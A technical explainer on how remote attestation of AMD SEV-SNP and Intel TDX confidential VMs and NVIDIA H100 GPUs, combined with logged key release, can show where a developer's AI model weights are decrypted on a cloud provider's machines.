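# Remote attestation and key release as evidence of where model weights are decrypted

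## What a developer cannot see on a partner's machines, and the basic concepts

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a computer's hardware signs a statement of the machine's identity and software, so that someone elsewhere can check what it is running. Companies use it to decide whether a machine may receive a secret, such as the key that decrypts an AI model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model). If a key service releases that key only to machines that pass attestation, and records each release, the developer that trained the model has some evidence of where its weights were decrypted.

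Developers want this evidence because they often run models on someone else's machines. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes two arrangements. The developer may rent virtual machines and AI chips and build its own service on them, or the cloud provider may run the model as its own product, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google does with Vertex AI.

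Either way, the provider's staff control the machines. They run the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, and on an ordinary server the hypervisor can read all the memory of the virtual machines it hosts. They also control the administrative interfaces for duplicating a virtual machine or changing its security policy, and they keep the logs. If an employee copies the memory of a running model, the developer finds out only if the provider's records show it and the provider passes them on. An intruder with administrator's rights could make the same copy and then edit the records. A provider can promise to lock its operators out, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that outsiders have trouble verifying such a promise. Amazon had a third party review its version of this lockout.

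Stolen weights are valuable because the thief pays to run the model but not to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The thief also escapes any monitoring and restrictions the developer had placed around the model.

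### Why encrypting the file does not settle it

Developers can encrypt weights on disk and on the network without much difficulty, and RAND puts both measures at the second of its five security levels. These measures don't protect the weights during inference, the running of a trained model. Inference consists mostly of multiplying the weights by numbers derived from the user's input, and the chip needs the actual values to do it. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference demands. So while a model is in service, readable weights are in some chip's memory in the provider's building.

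Encryption does achieve something useful, though. It turns the problem of guarding a file of several terabytes into the problem of guarding a short key. The usual way to organise this is envelope encryption, which uses two keys. A data encryption key $k_D$, typically 32 bytes long, encrypts the weights $W$. A second key $k_W$ then encrypts, or "wraps", the data encryption key:

$$C = \mathrm{Enc}(k_D, W), \qquad E = \mathrm{Enc}(k_W, k_D)$$

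The developer can leave both $C$ and $E$ in the provider's storage because neither is useful without $k_W$, which stays inside a key service. Anyone who wants to read the weights must first ask that service to unwrap $E$. The service can refuse the request and can log it, and it never has to handle the terabytes of weights.

### Hardware that signs a report about itself

The service should send the unwrapped key, $k_D$, only to a destination whose memory the provider's staff cannot read. If it sends the key to an ordinary server, the staff can read it out of memory, and the weights are no safer than before.

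A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that hardware isolates from the rest, including the operator's own software. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it, even the operating system's kernel cannot read the TEE's memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed proof of the code it is running. The most relevant kind here is the confidential VM, a whole virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host software. AMD sells this technology as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX. Most of the arithmetic happens on a GPU (graphics processing unit), so the GPU needs protection too, and NVIDIA introduced GPU confidential computing for this purpose with its H100. Where the processor and GPU each have a TEE, software in the confidential VM typically decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for transfer to the GPU, which decrypts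 them again, so the weights are readable in two places even when everything works.

A developer cannot observe any of this isolation remotely. Software on an unprotected machine can send any message a confidential VM would send, except one with a valid signature from a genuine chip. Attestation relies on that exception and needs three tools from cryptography.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a fixed function computes from a piece of firmware, software or configuration. If one bit of the input changes, so does the hash, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to find a different input with the same hash. A checker can therefore recognise the approved version by comparing the measurement with that version's known hash, called the reference value.

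A digital signature shows who produced a message. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. In attestation, the private key is stored inside the hardware, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the public key.

A nonce is a random number used once. The checking side sends it, and the hardware signs it together with the measurements. Without it, an attacker could record a good report and replay it later from a machine running different software.

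The signed report is called evidence, and someone still has to judge it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the usual vocabulary for this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical specifications for the internet, published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334. The document is informational and prescribes no protocol. In one of its examples, which is very close to the present case, a manufacturer ships an encrypted machine-learning model inside a device and releases the key only after the device passes attestation, because the customer who owns the device might want to look at the model. The problem is the same when a cloud provider takes the customer's place.

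Birkholz and colleagues define the parties by what they do. The attester, here the confidential VM with its GPU, produces evidence. The verifier checks the evidence and issues a result, often as a signed attestation token. The relying party, here the key service, acts on the result under its own policy. The verifier relies on an endorser, normally the chip maker, to vouch that the hardware can measure and sign properly, and on a reference value provider to supply the expected hashes.

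One company may hold several of these roles. In Google Cloud's attestation service, for instance, Google is the verifier and also maintains the verifier's policies, while AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are endorsers and a key management system can be the relying party. A developer who accepts that arrangement relies on the provider to check its own machines.

RFC 9334 also warns that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its owner's premises and distrust an identical one elsewhere. This warning applies to every cloud deployment, because the provider's machines are all outside the developer's premises.

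### From encrypted storage to a logged release

Real systems differ in detail, but the chain runs roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data encryption key, has the key service wrap that key, and uploads the encrypted weights and the wrapped key to the provider's storage.
2. The provider starts a confidential VM on a machine with a suitable GPU. As the VM starts, the platform measures the firmware and software that it loads.
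3. Software inside the VM asks for a nonce and generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key never leaves the VM.
4. The processor signs evidence that contains the measurements, the nonce and a hash of the new public key. The GPU signs a report of its own.
5. The verifier checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates, compares the measurements with the reference values, confirms the nonce, and issues an attestation token.
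6. The key service compares the token with a written policy, which might name the approved software and the acceptable firmware versions.
7. If the token satisfies the policy, the key service unwraps the data encryption key, encrypts it with the VM's public key, and sends it. Only the VM that holds the private key can open the reply.
8. The key service writes a release record: which key it released, when, and on what evidence.

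In this version, the VM collects the token and presents it. RFC 9334 calls this the passport model, and Google Cloud uses it. In the background-check model, the relying party instead receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier.

After the eighth step the weights are still encrypted. The VM then decrypts them where no one can observe it, and nothing in the chain signs a statement that it did so. The developer infers that the VM decrypted them because the key went to an environment that passed attestation, and the approved software uses such keys to load a model. This inference is usually safe, but it doesn't rule out decryption elsewhere. If a bug in the approved software leaked the 32-byte key, anyone who obtained it could decrypt the stored file on any machine, and the key service would have nothing to log.

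### What RAND asks of confidential computing

How strong the chain must be depends on the attacker. RAND grades security by the operations a system should withstand, starting with those of amateurs at SL1. An SL4 system can probably stop most standard operations by the world's leading cyber-capable institutions, the kind that top states can run more than 100 times a year. SL5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority, and RAND requires only a plausible defence against them. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much at these two levels, but overwhelmingly agreed that the strategic next step was confidential computing, which uses attested TEEs to protect data while a chip works on it. However, RAND did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024.

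SL4 sets three conditions on how a developer uses the technology. The TEE must resist physical attack, which GPU implementations at the time did not. It must run only audited, signed code that the developer has specified in advance, and that code must output nothing but the model's response. Finally, the TEE must generate the key itself and store it nowhere else.

The condition on the key, read literally, rules out the eight steps above, in which an outside service holds a key and sends it in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic repeat RAND's condition, but they also describe having a key service release the key only after attestation succeeds as one way to confine decryption to the TEE. An outside key service is one more place from which the key can leak, but it is also the natural place for someone other than the provider to keep a record. If the key never leaves its TEE, there is no release to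 log, and the developer would have to log something else, such as when it encrypted a copy of the weights for that TEE.

Other parts of SL4 are hard to reconcile with hosting by a partner. RAND suspected that standard cloud service could not meet its rules for isolating stored weights, though a "more boutique service" might. It wanted at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. At SL5, the weights, as well as their keys, would stay permanently inside tamper-proof devices that can run or fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no such device and wrote that SL5 was not achievable at the time.

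RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) has since adapted the framework to research know-how, with five new levels. For weights, the closer successor comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists. Its preliminary draft, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, calls for AI chips that can prove their identity without relying on trust in the host computer, and for continuous attestation checks with tamper-evident logs. The draft also describes remaining gaps. Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, still depended on a TEE in the main processor, and commercial threat models still excluded physical attack.

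### Five claims that a record might support

A release record could serve as evidence for several claims. These are easy to confuse, and some are much better supported than others.

1. Which software ran. The measurements bear on this directly, as far as they reach. They cover only the components that something measured, and a matching hash identifies a program without showing that the program is free of flaws.

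2. On which chip. Here the evidence is the signature, made with a key that should exist in one piece of hardware only. The claim fails if anyone extracts the key. A policy that accepts every genuine chip from a manufacturer is also weaker than it looks, since Birkholz and colleagues note that a manufacturer's endorsement may not be enough to decide which compliant devices should get access.

3. In which building. None of the eight steps measures a position. The developer needs a separate record that ties each chip to a site, and somebody has to keep that record accurate as machines move.

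4. At what time. If the verifier sends a nonce at $t_0$ and receives the evidence at $t_1$, the hardware signed somewhere between the two. The measurements inside may be much older, for instance from when the machine started, and the machine's state may change a moment after signing. Many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own, so the time in the record comes from the key service. It dates the release. The weights may then stay readable for weeks.

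5. That the weights were decrypted nowhere else. This is a claim about every other machine in the world, and a log of releases can support it only if each route to the readable weights runs through that log. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the ways in which attackers get around an otherwise comprehensive defence, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic give insecure backups as an example. The developer's own training cluster held the weights in readable form before the first upload. Even a perfect log from one key service covers only the keys in that service's care, and it has no entry for a copy that somebody encrypted under a different key or never encrypted at all.

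## How a confidential virtual machine proves what software it runs

The more of the confidential VM's software the measurements cover, the better a record supports the first claim, about which software ran. The firmware starts first, often followed by a bootloader. The kernel and a small temporary file system (the initial RAM disk) load next, followed by the operating system and its applications. The program that decrypts the weights is an application, so it starts last.

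*Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, by Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, examines SEV-SNP machines on commercial clouds and grades attestation by how far up this stack it reaches. At level 1 the verifier knows only that the VM runs in a genuine, up-to-date TEE. Level 2 adds the firmware, level 3 the kernel, and level 4 the operating system and applications. Chip makers typically support levels 1 and 2 directly. Levels 3 and 4 usually depend on measured boot, in which each stage hashes the next one before starting it. Hashing everything at launch would be simpler but would make the VM far too slow to start. A developer guarding model weights needs level 4, because the lower levels don't cover the program that handles the weights.

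### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD builds a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, into its server chips. While the host sets up a confidential VM, the Secure Processor computes a launch measurement, which is a hash covering the VM's firmware, the metadata of its memory pages and the starting state of its processor registers. Software inside the VM can later request an attestation report and can include 64 bytes of its own data in it.

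The Secure Processor normally signs the report with a key that belongs to one chip, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). *SEV-SNP Platform Attestation Using VirTEE/SEV* (Dewey and Gonzalez Villalobos, 2023), a guide from AMD, explains how to check the report. The checker downloads the VCEK's certificate from AMD's server using the chip's ID and the version numbers of its firmware and microcode. AMD's signing key must have signed that certificate, and AMD's root key must have signed the signing key. The checker then confirms that the chip ID and version numbers in the certificate match those in the report, and that the VCEK signed the report.

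The Internet-Draft *CoRIM-SEV* (2024) also provides for reports signed with a cloud provider's key, the VLEK, and identifies these by the provider's ID. This exception affects release records because the signature shows whose fleet the VM ran in but doesn't by itself identify the chip.

SEV-SNP has no hardware registers for measurements made after launch. Scopelliti and colleagues describe two ways around this. The VM's owner can store hashes of the kernel, RAM disk and kernel settings in the firmware, which then starts only components that match them. The launch measurement covers both the firmware and these hashes. Alternatively, the VM can include a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a software version of the chip that ordinary computers use to accumulate boot measurements. The virtual TPM runs at a higher privilege level than the operating system, and a hash of its key goes into the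 hardware's report. The verifier then checks two signed statements, one from the hardware and one from the virtual TPM.

### Intel TDX

Intel does much of this work in software called the TDX module, which it writes and signs. The module runs in a protected processor mode between the host and the confidential VMs. It creates the VMs, protects their memory and keeps their measurements. According to Intel's white paper, a loader checks Intel's signature on the module and records its hash before the module runs.

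| TDX field | What it holds | Closest SEV-SNP counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| MRSEAM | Hash of the TDX module | Version numbers of AMD's firmware, with no hash |
| MRTD | Hash of the VM's initial contents, mainly its firmware | Launch measurement |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Hashes that software in the VM adds during boot and later | None in hardware; a virtual TPM's registers |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes chosen by software in the VM | REPORT_DATA, also 64 bytes |

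Intel (2025) specifies how the fields fill up. As the host adds each memory page to a new VM, the TDX module feeds the page's address into the MRTD digest. A separate call feeds in the page's contents, 256 bytes at a time. Once the host finalises the build, MRTD never changes. The four RTMR registers start at zero, and software in the VM can extend them whenever it likes:

$$\mathrm{RTMR}_i \leftarrow \mathrm{SHA384}(\mathrm{RTMR}_i \,\|\, x)$$

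Here $x$ is the new measurement and $\|$ joins two strings. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so software can add to a register but can't erase or reorder its history. A malicious program that starts late in the boot can't hide that it ran if an earlier stage hashed it first.

The TDX module's report carries an authentication code that only the same processor can check. An Intel program called the Quoting Enclave, which runs on the same machine but outside the VM, verifies this code and signs a quote that can be checked elsewhere. A second Intel enclave certifies the Quoting Enclave's key, and Intel certifies the second enclave's key. A remote verifier follows these certificates back to Intel's root.

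The specification allows a provider to update the TDX module while VMs are running, but MRSEAM still holds the hash of the module that was present when the VM was created. A separate version number in the report identifies the current module. Intel treats the outdated hash as harmless because it assumes that updates always install a more secure module. However, a policy that checks only MRSEAM may be based on a module that is no longer in use.

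TDX also supports live migration, which moves a running VM to another physical machine without the VM detecting it. The weights would then be readable on a chip that isn't named in the release record. Migration needs a helper VM, and the host must commit to a particular helper before it finalises the new VM's measurements. The evidence includes a hash of any such helper, so a developer who wants the record to stay accurate can refuse to release keys to VMs that have a helper.

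### Tying the connection to one VM

The host carries all of a VM's network traffic. It could forward a genuine quote from an approved VM and then substitute its own public key, so that the key service encrypts the weights key to the host. REPORTDATA prevents this. The VM fills it with a hash of the key service's nonce $n$ and its own fresh public key $pk$:

$$\mathrm{REPORTDATA} = H(n \,\|\, pk)$$

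The key service receives $pk$ along with the quote and recomputes the hash. If the host has swapped in another public key, the hashes differ. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* documents the same construction for SEV-SNP, using the public key of a TLS connection, the kind that secures websites.

The hardware signs any 64 bytes it is given, so the binding works only together with the measurements. A dishonest operator can start a confidential VM with its own software and obtain a genuine quote for its own key. A key service that checks only whether the chip is genuine would accept that quote. If the service also checks the measurements, the quote shows that approved software requested the signature, and that software is supposed not to disclose the private key. Ten VMs started from the same image have the same measurements but different private keys, so only one of the VMs can decrypt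 the reply.

### What CENSUS could check on Google Cloud

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes a security company's attempt, as a customer, to verify confidential virtual machines on Google Cloud. The machines were A3 instances in private preview, with Intel Sapphire Rapids processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The testers could not start them through the normal console or command line and had to use instance groups. After every reboot, software in the VM had to switch the GPU to a "ready" state before the GPU would accept work, and the attestation report does not include that state.

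The testers verified TDX quotes through Intel Trust Authority, Intel's checking service, and by hand with certificates and revocation lists from Intel. The signatures and certificates behaved as documented. To see whether a customer can predict the measurements, the testers bundled the kernel, RAM disk and kernel settings from a standard Ubuntu 24.04 image into a single file, booted it, and compared the quote with the values they expected.

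| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| MRTD (guest firmware) | Reproduced with a Google tool, but without full source code |
| RTMR0 | Not computed in advance; harder to predict |
| RTMR1 | Exact match |
| RTMR2 and RTMR3 | Zero, as expected without a separate bootloader |
| MRSEAM (TDX module) | Not reproduced |
| Quoting Enclave | Rebuilt from source, with a matching hash |

(The report prints "RTMR2" twice in the row about zeros; RTMR3 is the obvious reading.)

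CENSUS calls this strong evidence that a customer can compute baseline values in advance, which seems right for the kernel. But these registers did not cover the files on the VM's main disk, where a program that loads weights would normally be. To reach level 4, the developer has to put that program in the measured bundle or have the kernel check the disk. Linux's dm-verity feature checks the disk by comparing each block with a tree of hashes, and the developer can put the top hash in the measured kernel settings.

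The GPU test exposed a related gap in the H100's signed report, which contains hashes of the GPU's own firmware, including firmware that the driver loads into it, but no measurement of the kernel driver. The driver runs on the main processor and sets up the encrypted session with the GPU, so a malicious driver could interfere with that session while the GPU still produced a valid report. The testers propose verifying the driver from the processor's side, with dm-verity or a similar mechanism. The test also found that version 565 of NVIDIA's driver crashed the VM's kernel, where the deployment guide specified version 550. In practice, a developer will therefore approve one exact version and recompute the measurements whenever it changes.

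Checking the processor and GPU together did not work as intended either, because compatibility problems stopped Intel Trust Authority's combined method from working on Google Cloud. The testers instead linked the two checks by hand. A server in the VM created a certificate, and the VM put the client's nonce and the certificate's hash into the TDX quote. After checking the quote, the client connected to the server, confirmed that it presented the same certificate, and asked for the GPU's attestation over that connection. This links the two checks, but the server generated the nonce for the GPU check, so the client had to trust the server's code to ensure that the GPU's report was fresh.

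CENSUS also noted that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each machine's attestation key, so it could sign a false quote that passed every check. The testers thought this unlikely. They compared having an outside service release the disk key after attestation with having a virtual TPM seal it inside the VM. The service can later refuse to release the key. Sealing needs no outside connection, but nobody outside can then revoke the key or log its use.

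### What has changed since

Intel lists source code for the TDX module with instructions for reproducible builds from August 2022 onwards. It also publishes a signed binary for every release in its *tdx-module* repository and aims to let users reproduce it. CENSUS reported that no official documentation or tools let outsiders rebuild the module and check its hash, but that was too strong even in April 2025.

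However, the GitHub issue *Reproducibility of MRSEAM for Intel TDX* (a-s-m-asadujjaman, 2024) points out that a rebuild needs the original build date, build number and update version, which a guest VM can't read. The issue had no reply by the end of January 2025. A developer should be able to get around the missing build details by hashing every published release and looking for the MRSEAM value among the hashes, so the gap looks mostly closed for those releases. The layers underneath are still opaque because neither Intel's microcode nor MCHECK, the routine that verifies the platform's configuration before TDX starts, is public.

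The combined check may also have become easier, because Google Cloud's own attestation service now accepts NVIDIA's endorsements too. This is a different route from the Intel one that failed. Each developer has to close the gap around the kernel driver by measuring the driver in its own VM, which requires no patch from NVIDIA.

### The provider's code inside the boundary

A confidential VM keeps the provider's staff out, but it may still contain the provider's software, such as the guest firmware on Google Cloud. Google supplies a signed binary and a tool for checking its hash, but CENSUS found that Google had not published the source code. A developer can confirm that the firmware is Google's, but can't rebuild it from source and would have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does. This matters because the firmware runs first and helps measure the software that loads after it. A malicious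 version could load a modified kernel and record the hash of the approved one.

Azure normally adds a larger component, the paravisor. In the slides *OpenHCL*, the Microsoft engineer Oo defines it as firmware that runs inside the guest at a higher privilege level. It provides the virtual TPM and lets Windows and older versions of Linux run in a confidential VM without being fully adapted for it. According to Microsoft, the hardware's report contains the paravisor's measurement and the virtual TPM's public key. The documentation of *Crate az_tdx_vtpm*, a library for attesting Azure VMs, shows that on TDX machines the key occupies the REPORTDATA field, so the developer's own nonce has to go into a quote signed by the virtual TPM. On Azure, both the proof of which kernel started and the evidence that this proof is fresh therefore depend on Microsoft's software as well as on the chip.

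Microsoft has since published the source of its OpenHCL paravisor, which was already in use on Azure, according to Phoronix's *Microsoft Open-Sources Rust-Written OpenHCL For Running Confidential Intel/AMD VMs*. Developers can now read the code, but to confirm that Azure runs it, they also need to build it and get the same measurement that Azure's hardware reports. Publishing the source did not by itself make that possible. Microsoft also lets fully adapted operating systems run without the paravisor, so developers willing to adapt theirs can avoid the problem.

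Scopelliti and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the SEV-SNP services they studied. Customers could verify many steps only in part, and still had to trust the provider to deploy secure software and report attestation data truthfully. This is a much smaller demand than trusting everyone with administrator rights, but the provider is still the party that the developer wanted to check.

### Approved code can still leak

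A matching hash does not prove that software is safe, as flaws in the TDX module show. Google reviewed the module with Intel in 2025, and *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports one flaw that let the host take full control of a confidential VM and four that could leak the module's own memory. The affected module was Intel's genuine production release, so its MRSEAM value would have matched the one a careful verifier expected. Intel has fixed all five flaws, in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the platform. Google found no sign that anyone had exploited them against its customers.

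When Intel fixes such a flaw, it raises the module's security version number, and a key service can refuse to release keys to machines that report a lower number. The service can't take back keys it has already released. Old release records are still accurate about which software ran, but the flaw changes what the developer can conclude from them. The developer can reassess those records only if they include the version numbers.

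The inference software deserves at least as much suspicion, because it handles the weights directly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list ways it could leak them, such as bugs in the code that parses users' input, flaws in libraries like PyTorch, and a debug mode that lets the operator look inside the virtual machine. The measurements would still match the expected values if the software had these bugs. Debug mode appears in the evidence as a separate flag, which the key service has to check.

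They reply first that everyone with something to lose should be able to audit the program's source code and confirm that it uses the weights only for inference. They recommend a generic program that can load many different models, partly because it would rarely need to change. Developers who rent machines and write their own inference software already know what is in it, but when the provider writes the software and runs the model as its own product, the audit is the developer's main protection.

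Auditing the source code doesn't show that the running program was built from it. An attacker who controls the build machine can insert a backdoor that doesn't appear in the source. With a reproducible build, two parties can detect this by compiling the same source independently and checking that the results are identical bit for bit. Every step has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the VM image. CENSUS found that one of Intel's build scripts reused an old build environment if one existed, which could change the result. Where exact reproduction isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, which is more laborious.

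Reproducible builds let auditors confirm that the running program matches the source code they reviewed, but don't help them find flaws in that code. The TDX module's source was open, and an earlier Google review and a joint review by Microsoft and Intel had found vulnerabilities in it. Version 1.5, which introduced live migration and other features, added 34,862 lines of code, and Swidowski and colleagues still found a way to take over a VM. Auditors have a better chance of catching the flaws in a small inference program with few dependencies. When they find one, the developer must fix it and also remove the old version's hash from the release policy. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version on genuine hardware, pass attestation, and use the known flaw to get at the weights.

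## How an H100 GPU proves its identity and state

A processor's evidence covers the VM and the firmware beneath it. But while a model is in service, its weights are mostly in GPU memory, so the developer also needs to know that the GPU is genuine, runs approved firmware and has its protections switched on. The H100 signs a separate report about this.

NVIDIA has published overviews of the process but few specifications. Most of the detail comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team at IBM Research and the Ohio State University. The team reconstructed the system by adding logging code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls from its closed software and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents.

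### Starting in confidential mode

The provider controls the host software that sets whether an H100 starts in confidential mode. According to NVIDIA, the host sets a persistent flag and resets the GPU. The GPU's firmware then wipes the memory and sets up a hardware firewall against unauthorised access before enabling PCIe, the bus that connects the GPU to the main processor. A dishonest provider could leave the flag off, but *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that a relying party can use the GPU's report to check that confidential mode is on. A third setting, for debugging, turns the GPU's performance counters back on. These counters can leak information about a running program, so a key service should check the report for this setting and refuse GPUs that have it on.

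Several small processors manage the GPU, and they start in a fixed order so that each one's firmware passes a signature check before it runs. The Foundation Security Processor starts first, then the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources, and then SEC2, which handles security tasks in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues take this order from an NVIDIA engineer's forum post.

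NVIDIA ships the GSP's firmware with the driver, which runs inside the confidential VM and copies the firmware into unprotected memory, where the host can alter it. The Foundation Security Processor makes its own copy of the first stage and checks NVIDIA's signature on it before letting it run. The first stage then checks the rest in the same way. If the host has altered either part, the signature check fails.

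During startup, the driver and the GSP also open an encrypted session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard by which a computer and a device identify each other and agree on keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the key agreement as a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In the textbook version, the driver picks a secret number $a$ and the GPU picks a secret number $b$. They send each other $g^a$ and $g^b$, where $g$ is a public value, and both can then compute the same secret:

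$$s = (g^b)^a = (g^a)^b$$

An eavesdropper on the bus sees $g^a$ and $g^b$ but cannot feasibly work out $s$. The driver and the GPU derive all their working keys from this secret. The keys that Gu and colleagues list for an H100 total 44: six for the GSP, six for SEC2, and 32 for the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. Each of the eight copy engines has four keys, one for each direction at each of two privilege levels.

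A Diffie-Hellman exchange prevents eavesdroppers from learning the shared key, but the driver needs the GPU's certificates to verify what is at the other end.

### The identity key and the five certificates

NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100 and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Gu and colleagues call this the device identity key. The GPU signs its reports with a separate key pair, the attestation key, and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it. The GPU derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so starting with different firmware produces a different key.

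The full chain has five certificates. The GPU supplies two, one for the attestation key and one for the device identity. The driver supplies NVIDIA's provisioner, model and root certificates. A compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching chain beneath it, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy. It then checks the signatures up the chain and uses NVIDIA's online revocation service to check whether any of the certificates have been withdrawn. Verifiers can also do these checks locally, for instance on a network without internet access, but NVIDIA warns that their revocation data may then be out of date.

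Gu and colleagues could not determine which of the GPU's processors signs the report. A conference talk suggested the Foundation Security Processor, but NVIDIA's patents suggested SEC2. They think the difference doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but developers still have to guess at a basic fact about the system.

### The report and its 64 records

Once the certificates pass, the verifier requests the report and supplies a nonce. The GPU returns the nonce with 64 measurement records and signs all of it with its attestation key. Each record contains a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or part of the configuration. A separate block lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the startup firmware stored on the card.

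NVIDIA publishes the reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests, with separate ones for driver and VBIOS releases. The verifier uses the version identifiers to fetch the right two files, checks their signatures, and compares each record with the allowed values. The GPU fails if any record doesn't match. In an example from Intel (2026), the first of two GPUs passes but the second doesn't match its manifests, so the overall result is false.

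A match shows that the GPU is running firmware NVIDIA released, but it is weaker evidence than a match for some of the software on the main processor. Most of the GPU's firmware is closed, so outsiders can't compile it and reproduce the hashes, as they can for Intel's Quoting Enclave. The developer has to trust NVIDIA about what the firmware does, and usually about the verdict too, because NVIDIA also runs the standard verifier. The driver manifest covers firmware that NVIDIA ships with the driver, but the kernel driver itself has to be measured from the VM's side.

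If everything matches, the GPU can switch to its ready state and accept programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the switch can happen only after attestation succeeds, but Gu and colleagues say the user decides whether to make it after seeing the result. CENSUS found that the signed report doesn't include the ready state. A key service therefore can't assume that a GPU that accepts work has passed attestation. It has to check the GPU's evidence itself or approve only VM software that checks it.

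### A block of weights on its way into the GPU

Suppose that the key service has released the key and software in the VM is loading a model. According to NVIDIA's description, each block of weights takes this route:

1. The software decrypts the block in the VM's private memory. Programs in the VM can now read it, although the processor still keeps it encrypted in the memory chips.
2. The GPU has no access to that private memory, so NVIDIA's software encrypts the block again with a copy engine's key and puts the result in a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer. The host can read this buffer but finds only ciphertext in it.
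3. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it, and writes the weights to the protected region of GPU memory.
4. The GPU's compute units read the weights from there each time they process a request.

The second encryption uses a method called AES-GCM with a 256-bit key:

$$(c_i, t_i) = \mathrm{AES\text{-}GCM}(k, \mathrm{IV}_i, w_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the block of weights, $c_i$ is the ciphertext, $t_i$ is a tag used to detect tampering, and $\mathrm{IV}_i$ is a 96-bit number that changes with every message. The sender and receiver each track this number with their own counter. If the host resends an old block, the GPU's counter has already advanced, so the tag doesn't match and the GPU rejects the block.

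The PCIe bus needs this protection. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites earlier research in which an observer reconstructed an unprotected neural network without loss by only listening to PCIe traffic.

The weights end up as plaintext in a region of GPU memory protected by access control. The firewall blocks the host from reading the region, compute units that have accessed it can't write outside it, and the copy engines encrypt any data that leaves it. NVIDIA doesn't encrypt the memory itself because it considers memory in the same package as the GPU chip secure against everyday physical attack tools. Jain and colleagues add that the GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model, so encrypting the memory would slow down every access.

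Because the H100's memory holds the weights in plaintext, someone who probed the memory or bypassed the firmware's access control could read them directly. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model, and Gu and colleagues think an attempt would probably destroy the chip. But RAND's SL4 calls for a TEE that resists physical attack, and plaintext memory makes it harder to claim that the H100 provides one.

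Accounts conflict on whether the newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says the B100 does, although its authors had no access to one in confidential mode. Jain and colleagues write that Blackwell, like Hopper (the H100's generation), leaves memory in plaintext. The second account seems more likely to be right, because Nertney and Mandakolathur list encryption of NVLink, the connection between GPUs, among Blackwell's features, but not encryption of this memory. NVIDIA's release notes do describe encrypted memory traffic on one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, but that card's memory is external to the GPU. It is safer to assume plaintext on the data-centre models unless NVIDIA documents otherwise.

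Jain and colleagues propose a partial software remedy that shuffles the weights and scatters them across physical memory, so that a raw copy no longer has an obvious structure. They report near-normal speeds in tests on LLaMA and Qwen models. They aim to make theft harder, and acknowledge that an attacker who can read the memory mappings can defeat the scheme.

The weights normally stay in GPU memory until the VM shuts down. The host then resets the GPU, and the GPU's firmware wipes the memory. NVIDIA's published sequence has no step in which the GPU signs a statement confirming the wipe, so the key-release record is more reliable evidence of when the exposure started than of when it ended.

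### What Gu and colleagues could confirm

Gu and colleagues tested this on a server with two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s, using SEV-SNP for the confidential VM. Their setup did not support several GPUs in one confidential VM, so they assigned the VM only one. They used two VM configurations, with versions 550 and 570 of NVIDIA's driver.

They first tested the firewall by acting as a hostile host. A GPU exposes its control registers to the host through a 16 MB window. They read the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first with confidential mode off and then with it on.

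| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of readable values fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042, which is good evidence that the firewall works but doesn't establish that the remaining fields are harmless. NVIDIA has not documented most of the registers, and Gu and colleagues asked it to explain what the exposed ones do and why the host needs them. Their scan only read the registers, so it didn't test what a host could do by writing to them.

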